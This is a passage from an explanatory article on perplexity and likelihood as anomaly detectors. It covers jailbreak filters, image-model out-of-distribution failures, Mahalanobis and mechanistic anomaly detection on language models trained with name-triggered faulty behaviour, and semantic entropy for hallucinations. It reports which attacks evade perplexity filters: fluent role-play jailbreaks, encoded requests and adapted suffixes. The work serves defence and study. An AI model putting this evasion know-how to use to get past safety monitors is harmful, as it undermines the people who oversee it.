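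### False positive rates and the prompts behind them

NVIDIA documents widely different false positive rates for its two rules. The suffix rule, which checks the beginning and end of a prompt, flags only 0.04% of harmless prompts. It caught 49 of 50 sample attacks, but NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50, so this result doesn't show how well the rule would detect new attacks.

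The length rule flags long, predictable prompts by dividing a prompt's length by its perplexity and comparing the result with a threshold of 89.79. A prompt with a length of 1,800 and a perplexity of 20 scores 90 and triggers an alarm. A suffix attack scores close to zero because its perplexity is so high.

Jailbreaks tend to score higher on this rule, with a median of 47.3 compared with 2.4 for harmless prompts. But long, predictable prompts are also common in legitimate use. The highest score in NVIDIA's data, 3,419, belongs to a prompt labelled harmless, and no jailbreak scored above 1,381. At the default threshold, the rule catches 31.19% of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of harmless prompts, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a jailbreak by only about 4.

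NVIDIA inspected the false alarms and found that many resembled system prompts, the standing instructions developers write for a model, and that some others were mislabelled. The company considers the rule generally safe for simple question answering, where users rarely send such long instructions. It also warns that both rules will flag far more harmless prompts if these contain code or languages other than English.

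The harmless prompts in each test help explain why the published rates differ so much:

| Filter | Harmless prompts in the test | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain filter, Jain and colleagues | 805 everyday instructions | 6.3% |
| Windowed filter, Jain and colleagues | The same instructions | 8.9% |
| Suffix rule, NVIDIA | Prompts from jailbreak and toxicity datasets, plus 1,000 ordinary instructions | 0.04% |
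| Length rule, NVIDIA | The same prompts | 7.44% |
| Word-pair filter, Boreiko and colleagues | 27,630 instructions of at least 16 tokens | About 0.1% |

The rates are not directly comparable because the filters also use different reference models and thresholds. The suffix rule skips prompts of 20 words or fewer, which removes many of the short messages that cause false alarms elsewhere. The test of the word-pair filter also left out short prompts.

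A false positive rate is an average over different kinds of harmless prompt, weighted by how common each kind is in the test. Suppose a filter flags 0.04% of English prose and 20% of prompts with pasted code. On a test set of prose alone, its false positive rate is 0.04%. On a website where one prompt in ten contains code, it is

0.9 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.04%

or about 50 times as high, although the filter is the same. The low false alarm rate of Alon and Kamfonas's classifier has a similar limitation. Two thirds of their harmless prompts came from a single dataset of instructions, and only 4% were messages that people had typed in conversations with GPT-4. A company that wants to know how often a filter would bother its own users has to test it on prompts from those users, and the share of alarms that are right would still depend on how rare attacks are.

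The choice of harmless prompts can also favour perplexity filters. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 versions of jailbreak filters, most of which classify text by its meaning. In one test, on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, a filter that prompted a language model to classify each one as harmful or not wrongly flagged 22% of them. The perplexity filter had the lowest false positive rate, since a question about poison can be as predictable as a question about cooking. Because perplexity measures predictability rather than meaning, the filter also lets harmful questions through.

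### Attacks that read like ordinary text

Boreiko and colleagues tested their word-pair filter against five kinds of attack on ten chat models. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded, counting filtered attacks as failures. None of the attacks was adapted to evade the filter.

| How the attack works | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random search for a suffix | 89% | 0% |
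| Search for a suffix guided by the model's gradients | 28% | 1% |
| Repeated variation of readable prompts | 22% | 16% |
| Search among probable continuations | 10% | 9% |
| Another language model rewrites the request | 14% | 13% |

The filter almost eliminated the two attacks that produce unreadable strings, including the one that worked best without it. It had little effect on the other three, which keep the prompt fairly fluent. A filter can therefore make a system safer even if it misses most readable attacks, as long as it stops the strongest attacks. But attackers can change their methods. When Boreiko and colleagues altered the random search so that its suffixes passed the filter, the attack still succeeded in 82% of cases.

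Wang and colleagues found a larger gap with a perplexity filter that used Llama 2 as its reference model. They tested it on nine kinds of attack, including 1,000 human-written jailbreaks collected online, requests in Bengali, prompts that split a request into harmless-looking parts, and conversations that approach a harmful subject over several messages. The filter missed 62% of the suffix attacks and every attack of the other eight kinds.

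This result on suffixes is much worse than the one Jain and colleagues reported, although both teams set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. That rule may partly explain the difference, because the highest value depends on a single prompt, so one odd request can raise the threshold. The teams also used different reference models and generated their suffixes against different chat models. The rule does not guarantee similar performance in a new setting, even for the attacks that perplexity filters handle best.

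The filter also did little to protect the chat model, a later version of Llama. The average success rate across the nine kinds of attack was 23.7% without a filter and 23.9% with the perplexity filter. The success rate of suffix attacks fell only from 13% to 10%. Many of the suffixes that the filter caught would have failed anyway, because the chat model refused the request.

Newer chat models do not change the filter's task, because it still judges the same kind of text. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources. These used methods such as role-play, invented characters and hypothetical scenarios. They tried each prompt on six open models at five detector thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The detector flagged none of them, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks. Success depended mainly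 on the chat model. IBM's Granite 4.1 accounted for 260 of the 346 successes, and two other models resisted every attack.

The 3,000 records provide far less independent evidence than 3,000 different prompts would, because they consist of 100 prompts repeated 30 times each. If those 100 prompts were a random sample of fluent jailbreaks, finding no detections would still be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%, which would be poor but not zero.

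The detector also differed from Alon and Kamfonas's. Pratap and colleagues used a version based on a token ratio, with a sliding window of ten tokens. The paper counts 803 records as filtered although none exceeded a threshold, so the exact role of the ratio is unclear. The prompts included no unreadable suffixes, which would have shown whether this version can detect anything. The researchers also didn't measure how often it makes a chat model refuse harmless requests, and the absence of alarms on jailbreaks is not evidence about false alarms. Their result agrees with the 23 misses out of 23 in Alon and Kamfonas's test and with the misses in Wang and colleagues' comparison. In the same study, a monitor that adds up evidence over a whole conversation raised alarms but also missed most of the successful attacks.

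Attackers can also encode a harmful request, for example by shifting every letter along the alphabet, and rely on the chat model to decode it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) applied five encodings to about 20,000 prompts and scored the results with three small language models. The perplexities of encoded and ordinary prompts overlapped too much to separate the two clearly, even though encoded text looks strange to people.

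Text encoded in binary can have low perplexity even when a model can't predict the next digit, because each digit is either 0 or 1. If each digit is one token and the model gives both options a probability of 50%, the surprisal is one bit per token and the perplexity is 2, lower than that of most English prose.

Zychlinski and Kainan got better results by counting how many characters each token contains. Tokenizers have single tokens for common words but split unfamiliar strings into short pieces. In one example, a 613-character passage took 128 tokens in English and 294 after the researchers shifted each letter by three places. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a threshold of 2.92 characters per token sorted 99.8% of the prompts correctly, although the researchers chose the threshold on the same data. The method also could not reliably distinguish encoded English from ordinary Chinese and Arabic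 until they added a second tokenizer. The method does not help against readable jailbreaks, because they contain ordinary words.

### What to do with an alarm

Jain and colleagues considered it unacceptable to reject every prompt that a perplexity filter flags, because they estimated that this would turn away about one harmless prompt in ten. They suggested using the filter as one layer of a larger system, which could pass suspicious prompts to other defences or help identify malicious users.

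Another language model could paraphrase a flagged prompt before the chat model receives it. The paraphrase should keep the meaning of a harmless request, but it is unlikely to preserve the exact sequence of tokens that an adversarial suffix depends on. After a false alarm, the user would get a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. This makes a false positive rate of several percent easier to accept, but it doesn't stop attacks that never trigger the filter.

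Other layers would have to catch the readable attacks. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the perplexity filter missed all 1,000 human-written jailbreaks, while a filter that uses a language model to reason about each prompt missed only 0.9% of them. The reasoning filter also stopped every suffix attack, so a perplexity filter would have added no protection against either kind. But the reasoning filter was much slower, and the perplexity filter added almost no delay. The main reason to use perplexity as an extra layer is therefore that it takes little compute, especially if the reference model is as small as GPT-2 or a table of word pairs.

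## Why is low likelihood a poor test for anomalies?

A detector that flags improbable inputs can miss anomalies that are simpler than the normal data, because simple inputs tend to get high likelihoods. For example, image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs like those they were trained on. A better model might not solve this problem. For continuous data, how inputs rank by likelihood also depends on the coordinates used to describe them. Both problems also affect detectors that read a language model's activations.

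### The threshold rule and the house numbers

In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed a way to recognise inputs that a neural network is not equipped to handle. A developer fits a density to normal examples and chooses a threshold so that, say, 95% of normal data lie above it. The system makes no prediction for inputs below the threshold, since the network probably saw few similar examples in training. This threshold fixes the false positive rate at 5% but not the recall, which depends on whether anomalies get low densities.

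For many years researchers could not fit good densities to images, until networks such as Glow and PixelCNN, which generate convincing small images and can compute the likelihood of any image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether these likelihoods reveal unfamiliar inputs. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks, and scored images of house numbers from SVHN. They also trained Glow on pictures of clothing and scored handwritten digits. The table gives the average surprisal in bits per dimension, which is the surprisal of an image divided by the number of values that describe it.

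| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | House numbers (SVHN): 2.389 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | Handwritten digits (MNIST): 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). A difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, so the model gives a typical house number a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical photograph. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images cannot explain the difference in averages. PixelCNN and a third type of model produced the same result. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave lower likelihoods to the photographs, so the effect did not occur in reverse.

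The effect persists in newer models. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) measured how well low likelihood identifies images of house numbers when models are trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The AUROC was 0.063 for a model similar to Glow and 0.064 for a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. Both models therefore gave the house number a higher likelihood than the photograph in about 94% of pairs.

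With an AUROC so far below 0.5, one might simply reverse the rule and flag images with high likelihood. Results from Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, show why this would not work in general. They scored many kinds of image with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10:

| Images to detect | AUROC, flagging low likelihood | AUROC, flagging high likelihood |
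|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| A single flat colour | 0.024 | 0.976 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.391 |
| Faces | 0.621 | 0.379 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The last column is one minus the middle one. The reversed rule finds house numbers but misses all the noise. A developer who does not know what the anomalies will look like has no way to choose between the two rules.

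### Simple images score high

The order of the rows suggests that likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is. Serrà and colleagues tested this by averaging images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image was one flat colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew, although none of the images resembled a photograph of a dog or a truck.

They then compared likelihoods with file sizes. Lossless compression, such as PNG, makes small files from simple images and large ones from complicated images. Across all the datasets, likelihood and compressed size had a correlation stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and stronger than −0.75 for models trained on images of clothing. File size alone would therefore detect anomalies about as well as these neural networks do.

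Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, traced the effect to small-scale detail. They trained a full PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from all earlier ones, and a local version that uses only earlier pixels within three rows and columns. On new CIFAR-10 photographs, the full model used 3.12 bits per value and the local one used 3.25. Both used 2.13 bits per value on images of house numbers.

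The local model has no information about the overall layout of an image, and Zhang and colleagues found that the images it generates have no recognisable content. Yet its surprisal on photographs is only 0.13 bits per value higher than the full model's, so everything the full model learned about larger shapes, including the shape of a dog, lowers surprisal by just that amount. The house numbers have an advantage of 0.99 bits, almost eight times as much, so content has little influence on the total likelihood.

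### Less variety means less surprisal

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the same results with the identity that splits average surprisal into variety and ignorance. Let N be the source of normal data, A the source of anomalies and M the model. The average surprisals are

normal data: H(N) + KL(N ‖ M)

anomalies: H(A) + KL(A ‖ M)

If the model is perfect, KL(N ‖ M), its mismatch with the normal data, is zero. Anomalies still have the lower average surprisal whenever

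KL(A ‖ M) < H(N) − H(A).

Suppose a model perfectly fits the normal images, in which each pixel has a 50% probability of being black and otherwise has one of eight other shades with equal probability. A black pixel has a surprisal of 1 bit and any other pixel 4 bits, so normal images average 2.5 bits per pixel. The anomalies use the same shades, but 90% of their pixels are black.

| | Entropy | Mismatch with the model | Average surprisal |
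|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 2.50 bits | 0 | 2.50 bits |
| Mostly black images | 0.77 bits | 0.53 bits | 1.30 bits |

Being different adds only 0.53 bits to the mostly black images' average surprisal, while their lack of variety lowers it by 1.73 bits. Averages could hide many exceptions, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher likelihood than a random normal image. That chance is at least 1 − σ²/μ², where μ is the average difference in log-likelihood and σ² its variance. For images with 1,000 independent pixels, the bound is 99.8%, so a threshold on surprisal would flag nearly every normal image before it flagged an anomaly.

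Nobody has measured how much of the difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN comes from entropy, because entropy is hard to estimate for images. Researchers also disagree about whether the models are just poor. If no image could belong to both datasets, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give SVHN's house numbers a density of zero, and their surprisal would be infinite. Real models don't do this, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the explanation.

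A result from Kamkari and colleagues suggests that poor model fit cannot fully explain why low likelihood is a poor test for anomalies. They used a model trained on images of clothing to generate new images, then scored those images with the same model. A model fits its own output perfectly by definition, yet the generated images got notably lower likelihoods than handwritten digits.

### A high density can cover a tiny volume

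These models assign high likelihoods to handwritten digits and house numbers but never generate them. Kamkari and colleagues explain this by distinguishing density from probability. A region's probability is roughly its density times its volume, so a region with enormous density can still have almost no probability if it is small enough.

They illustrate this with two clusters of points in three dimensions. In a simplified version, normal data fill a sheet 1 unit long, 1 unit wide and 0.0001 units thick. Anomalies lie along a rod 1 unit long and 0.0001 units wide and thick. The model gives the sheet 99.9% of the probability and the rod 0.1%.

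| | Probability | Volume | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet (normal) | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 9,990 |
| Rod (anomalies) | 0.001 | 0.00000001 | 100,000 |

Only one sample in 1,000 comes from the rod, but its density is ten times as high. The probability could be far smaller still if the rod were thinner. Simple images resemble the rod because they can vary in fewer directions than complicated ones. This also explains why the effect runs in one direction only. If the anomalies could vary in more directions than the normal data, a high density over such a large region would give them a high probability, and the model would generate them. (The typical set, which Nalisnick and colleagues proposed as an explanation, also relies on the difference between density and probability.)

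To test the idea, Kamkari and colleagues estimated the number of directions in which each image can vary under the model, and also flagged images with high likelihood but few such directions. For house numbers, this raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 with the Glow-like model and from 0.064 to 0.944 with the diffusion model. For faces, the AUROC with the first model rose only from 0.391 to 0.655. The number of directions therefore explains much of the failure on the simplest images, but the test still misses many other anomalies.

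The explanations mostly fit together. Small-scale detail explains why a model raises the density of images it was not trained on, low entropy explains why simple images gain the most, and small volume explains why the model does not generate them. They disagree mainly about whether the two collections of images overlap. Kamkari and colleagues think it very plausible that no image belongs to both, while the entropy explanation assumes some overlap.

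### A change of coordinates can reverse the ranking

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, set aside all questions of fit and assume that the true density is known. Their argument rests on the rule for changing variables. If z = f(x) is another way of recording the same data, then in one dimension

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

where f′ is the derivative of f. Where f stretches the scale, the same probability covers a longer stretch and the density falls. Where f compresses the scale, the density rises.

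A hypothetical factory makes cubes with side length x between 0 and 1 cm. The density of x is 2x, so larger cubes are more common. An inspector could record the side length, the area of a face (x²) or the volume (x³), and any of these fully identifies the cube. Changing the measurement divides the density by the derivative of the new measurement with respect to x, so the density is 2x / (2x) = 1 for area and 2x / (3x²) = 2 / (3x) for volume.

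| Recorded quantity | Density for a 0.1 cm cube | Density for a 0.9 cm cube | The 5% with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.2 | 1.8 | Cubes with sides under 0.22 cm |
| Face area | 1 | 1 | No cube stands out |
| Volume | 6.7 | 0.74 | Cubes with sides over 0.97 cm |

The inspector would flag the smallest cubes after measuring sides and the largest after measuring volumes, even though the cubes are the same and every density is exactly right. Face area has the same density for every cube, so measuring it would give the inspector no reason to flag any of them.

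Le Lan and Dinh prove that for practically any continuous data, some change of coordinates makes the density uniform. In one dimension, this change replaces x with the share of the data below x, which is x² for the cubes. Other changes of coordinates can produce any ranking of the points by density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Transforming all the data into a standard bell curve therefore does not guarantee that the anomalies end up in the tails.

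Their proofs use coordinates designed to mislead the detector, and developers have no reason to choose such coordinates. The proofs therefore rule out a guarantee but do not show that a particular detector fails. Still, data arrive in coordinates that somebody chose for other purposes, such as those set by the colour response of a camera sensor. In one of their examples, an image has a few white pixels and the rest are dark. White and black have the same density, because the black pixels are spread over about 1,000 times as many shades. The threshold rule flags only one shade of dark grey, while a person would point to the white pixels.

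A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because both contain the factor |f′(x)|, which cancels. But choosing the second density requires guessing what anomalies look like.

Text is discrete, so the argument does not apply to it directly. Each text has a probability, not a density, and relabeling the texts leaves their probabilities unchanged. But which outcome is most probable can still depend on which texts count as the same outcome. Suppose a model answers "yes" with a probability of 40% and "no", "nope" and "not at all" with 20% each. "Yes" is the most probable string, but the three negative answers total 60%, so "no" is the most probable meaning. Le Lan and Dinh mention the choice of tokens and the choice of language as similar decisions.

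The entropy explanation does not need this adjustment, because the identity behind it also holds for discrete data. Repetitive text has little variety, so it can get a low surprisal even when it looks odd. For example, GPT-2 gave rows of exclamation marks a perplexity below 18.

### Mahalanobis distance is surprisal under a bell curve

Activations are continuous, so both problems can affect detectors that use them. Such a detector records a model's activations on normal inputs and measures how far the activations on a new input lie from these. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance d:

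d(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of activations, μ is their average on normal inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. For a single activation, d is the number of standard deviations it is from its average. If two unrelated activations have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a deviation of 10 in the first gives a distance of 1, and a deviation of 1 in the second gives a distance of 10.

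Now fit a Gaussian, the bell curve in several dimensions, with the same μ and Σ. For k activations its density is

p(x) = exp(−d(x)² / 2) / √((2π)ᵏ |Σ|)

where |Σ| is the determinant of the matrix. The surprisal in natural-log units is then

−ln p(x) = ½ d(x)² + ½ ln((2π)ᵏ |Σ|).

The last term is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance gives the same order as ranking them by surprisal under the Gaussian. A detector that uses this distance is therefore applying Bishop's rule. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a simple Gaussian can reproduce the failures of deep image models, so the failures do not require a complicated network.

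A Gaussian that fits normal data better can be worse at detecting anomalies. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, fitted one Gaussian per class to an image classifier's activations, as a common version of the Mahalanobis method does. They then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrix in steps towards one that treats all directions alike, and detection improved at every step.

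They show how this can happen with one-dimensional data. Normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred on 0 fits the normal data perfectly and flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred far below 0 fits the normal data terribly, but it ranks larger values as more anomalous, which raises the AUROC to 0.921. The second model detects anomalies better because they all happen to lie on one side, which nobody could learn from the normal data.

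A detector that uses thousands of activations has the same problem in every direction of activation space. When Li and colleagues used examples of the anomalies to select the relevant directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one kind of anomaly made other kinds harder to detect. Sometimes the activations contain hardly any relevant information. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. The classifier had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so their activations overlapped.

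### Detecting unusual behaviour inside language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies these methods to a model's internal processing to detect when the model reaches an answer in an unusual way, even if nobody can tell from the answer itself. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested it on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly if the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb if it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of texts and several other subjects.

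The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-type names, then had to separate the two kinds of behaviour on hard questions with new names. A useful detector therefore had to ignore harmless novelty, such as a harder sum or an unfamiliar name, and respond only to the changed behaviour.

Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. A method that compares each input with its nearest neighbours did slightly better, at 0.846 and 0.762. The averages conceal large differences between tasks, shown here as means over all detectors:

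| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Population of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of texts | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On the population task, the detectors worked well for one model and were no better than guessing for the other, although both models had learned the two behaviours. The task was also unusually hard for the detectors because nearly all the easy questions with Alice-type names had the answer "true" and none of the hard ones did. Even the normal test cases therefore differed sharply from what the detectors had learned. The sentiment task did not have this problem, so it cannot explain the low scores there.

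A more flexible density did not help. For Llama, Johnston and colleagues also trained a normalizing flow, a network of the same family as Glow, on the activations. Its likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.581, below the 0.741 of the plain Mahalanobis distance. They trained the flow on activations from the model before fine-tuning, which may have made it less suitable. But the Mahalanobis distance computed from the flow's output reached 0.737, so the activations still contained the relevant information.

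The detectors also responded to more than wrong answers. On questions where the faulty rule gives the correct answer, the Mahalanobis distance separated the two behaviours slightly better than on questions where the answers differed, with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.790 for Mistral and 0.750 against 0.712 for Llama. For the purpose of the study, these were correct detections because the model was using the wrong method. An operator who only wanted to catch wrong answers would count them as false alarms.

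The names in the prompts also helped the detectors. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous prompt contained Bob, so a detector could succeed by reacting to the new name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection for Mistral improved on only one task and stayed the same or got worse on the rest. They conclude that the methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and more realistic tests.

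### Harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks

Some recent jailbreak detectors, including JailDAM and SelfGuard, also learn mainly from harmless examples. Both check prompts that combine an image with text. JailDAM compares a prompt with a stored list of unsafe concepts derived from usage policies. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds two other signs of an attack: an image that does not match the text, and a format that disguises a request. Both detectors treat departures from normal prompts as evidence of harm, though neither computes a likelihood for the prompt.

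On three standard collections of attacks mixed with ordinary harmless prompts, SelfGuard had an overall AUROC of 0.975 and JailDAM had one of 0.955. Jing and colleagues then tested harmless prompts that share some feature with jailbreaks or are unusual in other ways. Each row of the table covers 218 prompts.

| Harmless prompts | Flagged by SelfGuard | Flagged by JailDAM |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text only loosely related | 3.7% | 30.3% |
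| Role-play instructions | 6.9% | 33.9% |
| Safety-sensitive words | 18.3% | 81.7% |
| Templates, long questions, several steps of reasoning | 20.2% | 34.9% |

SelfGuard is a competing detector, and its developers both reported the high rates for JailDAM and designed the prompts. Even so, SelfGuard itself flagged 40 of the 218 harmless prompts with safety-sensitive words. It flagged slightly more of the prompts in the last row, which need not mention anything dangerous. Both detectors caught more than 99% of the attacks in that row's test, so the difference between them isn't due to SelfGuard being more lenient.

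The threshold has a large effect on these rates. SelfGuard's published precision and recall at each threshold match a test with 218 attacks and 218 harmless prompts, which gives the following counts:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 218 (100%) | 38 (17.4%) |
| 0.40 | 214 (98.2%) | 30 (13.8%) |
| 0.45 | 200 (91.7%) | 12 (5.5%) |
| 0.50 | 150 (68.8%) | 2 (0.9%) |

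The choice of harmless prompts can change how well a detector appears to work as much as the threshold does. One group of attacks hides the request by writing it as text inside an image. JailDAM distinguished a modified version of these attacks from ordinary image questions with an AUROC of 0.826. Jing and colleagues then replaced the ordinary questions with harmless requests also written inside images, many of them worded to sound dangerous. JailDAM's AUROC fell to 0.545, close to guessing, while SelfGuard's stayed at 0.998.

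SelfGuard's advantage probably comes from its training. Its developers altered harmless prompts to imitate attacks and trained the detector to tell the altered prompts from the originals. They also trained it to ignore harmless changes, such as a paraphrase or a cropped image. The detector therefore has some information about which departures from normal prompts matter. A density fitted only to normal data lacks this information.

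How useful this information is depends on how closely the imitated anomalies match real ones. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a classifier learned to recognise keyboards, porcupines, and a third class for everything else, whose only training examples were cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. SelfGuard, however, did well on several kinds of attack that its developers had not imitated, including images with changes to individual pixels. Its developers have not tested it against attackers who adapt both the image and the text to avoid detection.

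## Does an improbable answer mean a wrong answer?

Low probability is weak evidence that a model's answer is wrong, because a model can spread its probability over many wordings of a correct answer. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring uncertainty, often works better. But neither method detects errors that the model makes almost every time, and such errors are common on hard questions.

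Confidence checks on a model's own answers look for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no support.

### Three scores for an answer

Sequence probability is the probability of the whole answer. The average log-probability is the average surprisal with a minus sign, so it ranks answers in the same order as perplexity does. The lowest token probability ignores everything except the least probable token. These three scores can disagree about which answer looks most suspicious:

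| Answer | Sequence probability | Average surprisal | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 30% | 30% | 1.74 bits | 30% |
| 20 tokens at 80% each | 1.2% | 0.32 bits | 80% |
| Nine tokens at 95%, one at 5% | 3.2% | 0.50 bits | 5% |

Sequence probability falls with length, so it flags the 20-token answer even though every token in it was easy to predict. The average flags the one-word answer, where the whole choice between possible replies is made in a single token. If the 5% token in the last row is a wrong year, the other tokens reduce its effect on the average. The lowest token probability would catch that year, but it would also flag a correct rare name, and it is more likely to flag long answers because they have more tokens that might score low.

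Averaging is partly justified. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent. The number of tokens in an answer therefore roughly indicates how improbable the answer would be without the question, and dividing by it corrects for some of that. This correction improves accuracy on some tests and reduces it on others. When the largest GPT-3 model had to choose the best continuation of a passage in a test called HellaSwag, the option with the highest average log-probability was right 77.2% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the option with the highest sequence probability. On easy school science questions, sequence probability did better, with 73.5% against 67.0%.

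### Competition between phrasings

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 8% to each of ten phrasings of the right answer and 20% to one wrong answer. The wrong answer has a surprisal of 2.3 bits and each correct phrasing has 3.6 bits, so a monitor that flags improbable answers would flag all ten correct phrasings before the error. Yet the correct phrasings have a combined probability of 80%, so an answer sampled from the model would be right four times out of five.

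The entropy also depends on what counts as a separate answer:

over strings: 10 × 0.08 × 3.64 + 0.20 × 2.32 = 3.38 bits

over meanings: 0.80 × 0.32 + 0.20 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits

Most of the 3.38 bits come from the choice of words, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface form competition. In one of their examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but a language model also gives probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list, and this lowers the probability of the right answer. In another example, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "Canada" the higher probability if the list spells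 the right answer "U.S. of A."

To test this explanation, researchers asked GPT-3 questions about cause and effect. When asked why a bar closed, the model gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the first answer is about 55 times as probable, although both are good answers. The researchers then reversed the order and scored the words "the bar closed" after each answer. The score was about −12 in both cases, because the scored words were the same and no longer competed with other wordings for probability.

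Reversing all the questions this way improved accuracy much less. Averaged over eight models, the accuracy of raw probability rose only from 71.9% to 72.7%. This result gives only modest support to Holtzman and colleagues' view that competition is the main reason raw probability does badly. But the reversed sentences may have been less natural, which could have lowered accuracy somewhat.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much harm competition between wordings can do. If the probability left over after adding up all the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two, it cannot change which one wins, even if all of it belongs to other wordings of the runner-up. With 55% for "whirlpool bath" and 35% for "puddle", the remaining 10% is less than the 20-point gap, so competition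 cannot change the result. If a list contained the wrong answer at 20% and only one of the ten correct phrasings at 8%, the remaining 72% would far exceed the 12-point gap, and competition could decide the result.

Showing instruction-tuned models the options and two solved examples in the prompt almost removed competition, which could then have affected at most 5% of their answers on each of three datasets. But showing the options made some models without such tuning substantially less accurate, even though it moved probability onto the options. So competition is only one reason the most probable option can be wrong. A monitor that checks free-form answers usually can't use this remedy, because it has no list of options to show.

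### Measuring entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy deals with competition by treating all wordings of an answer as one outcome. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published the best-known version in *Nature*. It has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. The study used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that neither could be true while the other was false. The comparison takes the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match as answers to a question about that capital. The researchers had GPT-3.5 judge entailment.
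3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

For step 3, the researchers averaged log-probabilities over tokens so that long answers would not get less weight, which they acknowledge has little theoretical support. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group instead of token probabilities. If ten samples split eight to two, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits, as in the example above. The two versions performed about equally well.

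The entropy describes the question as a whole, so the right and wrong answers in the example both score 0.72 bits. To identify which one to distrust, a monitor would also have to check which group each answer belongs to. Ten samples can also be too few to reveal occasional disagreement. If a model gives an answer with a different meaning 5% of the time, all ten samples will still agree in 60% of cases, and the measured entropy will be zero.

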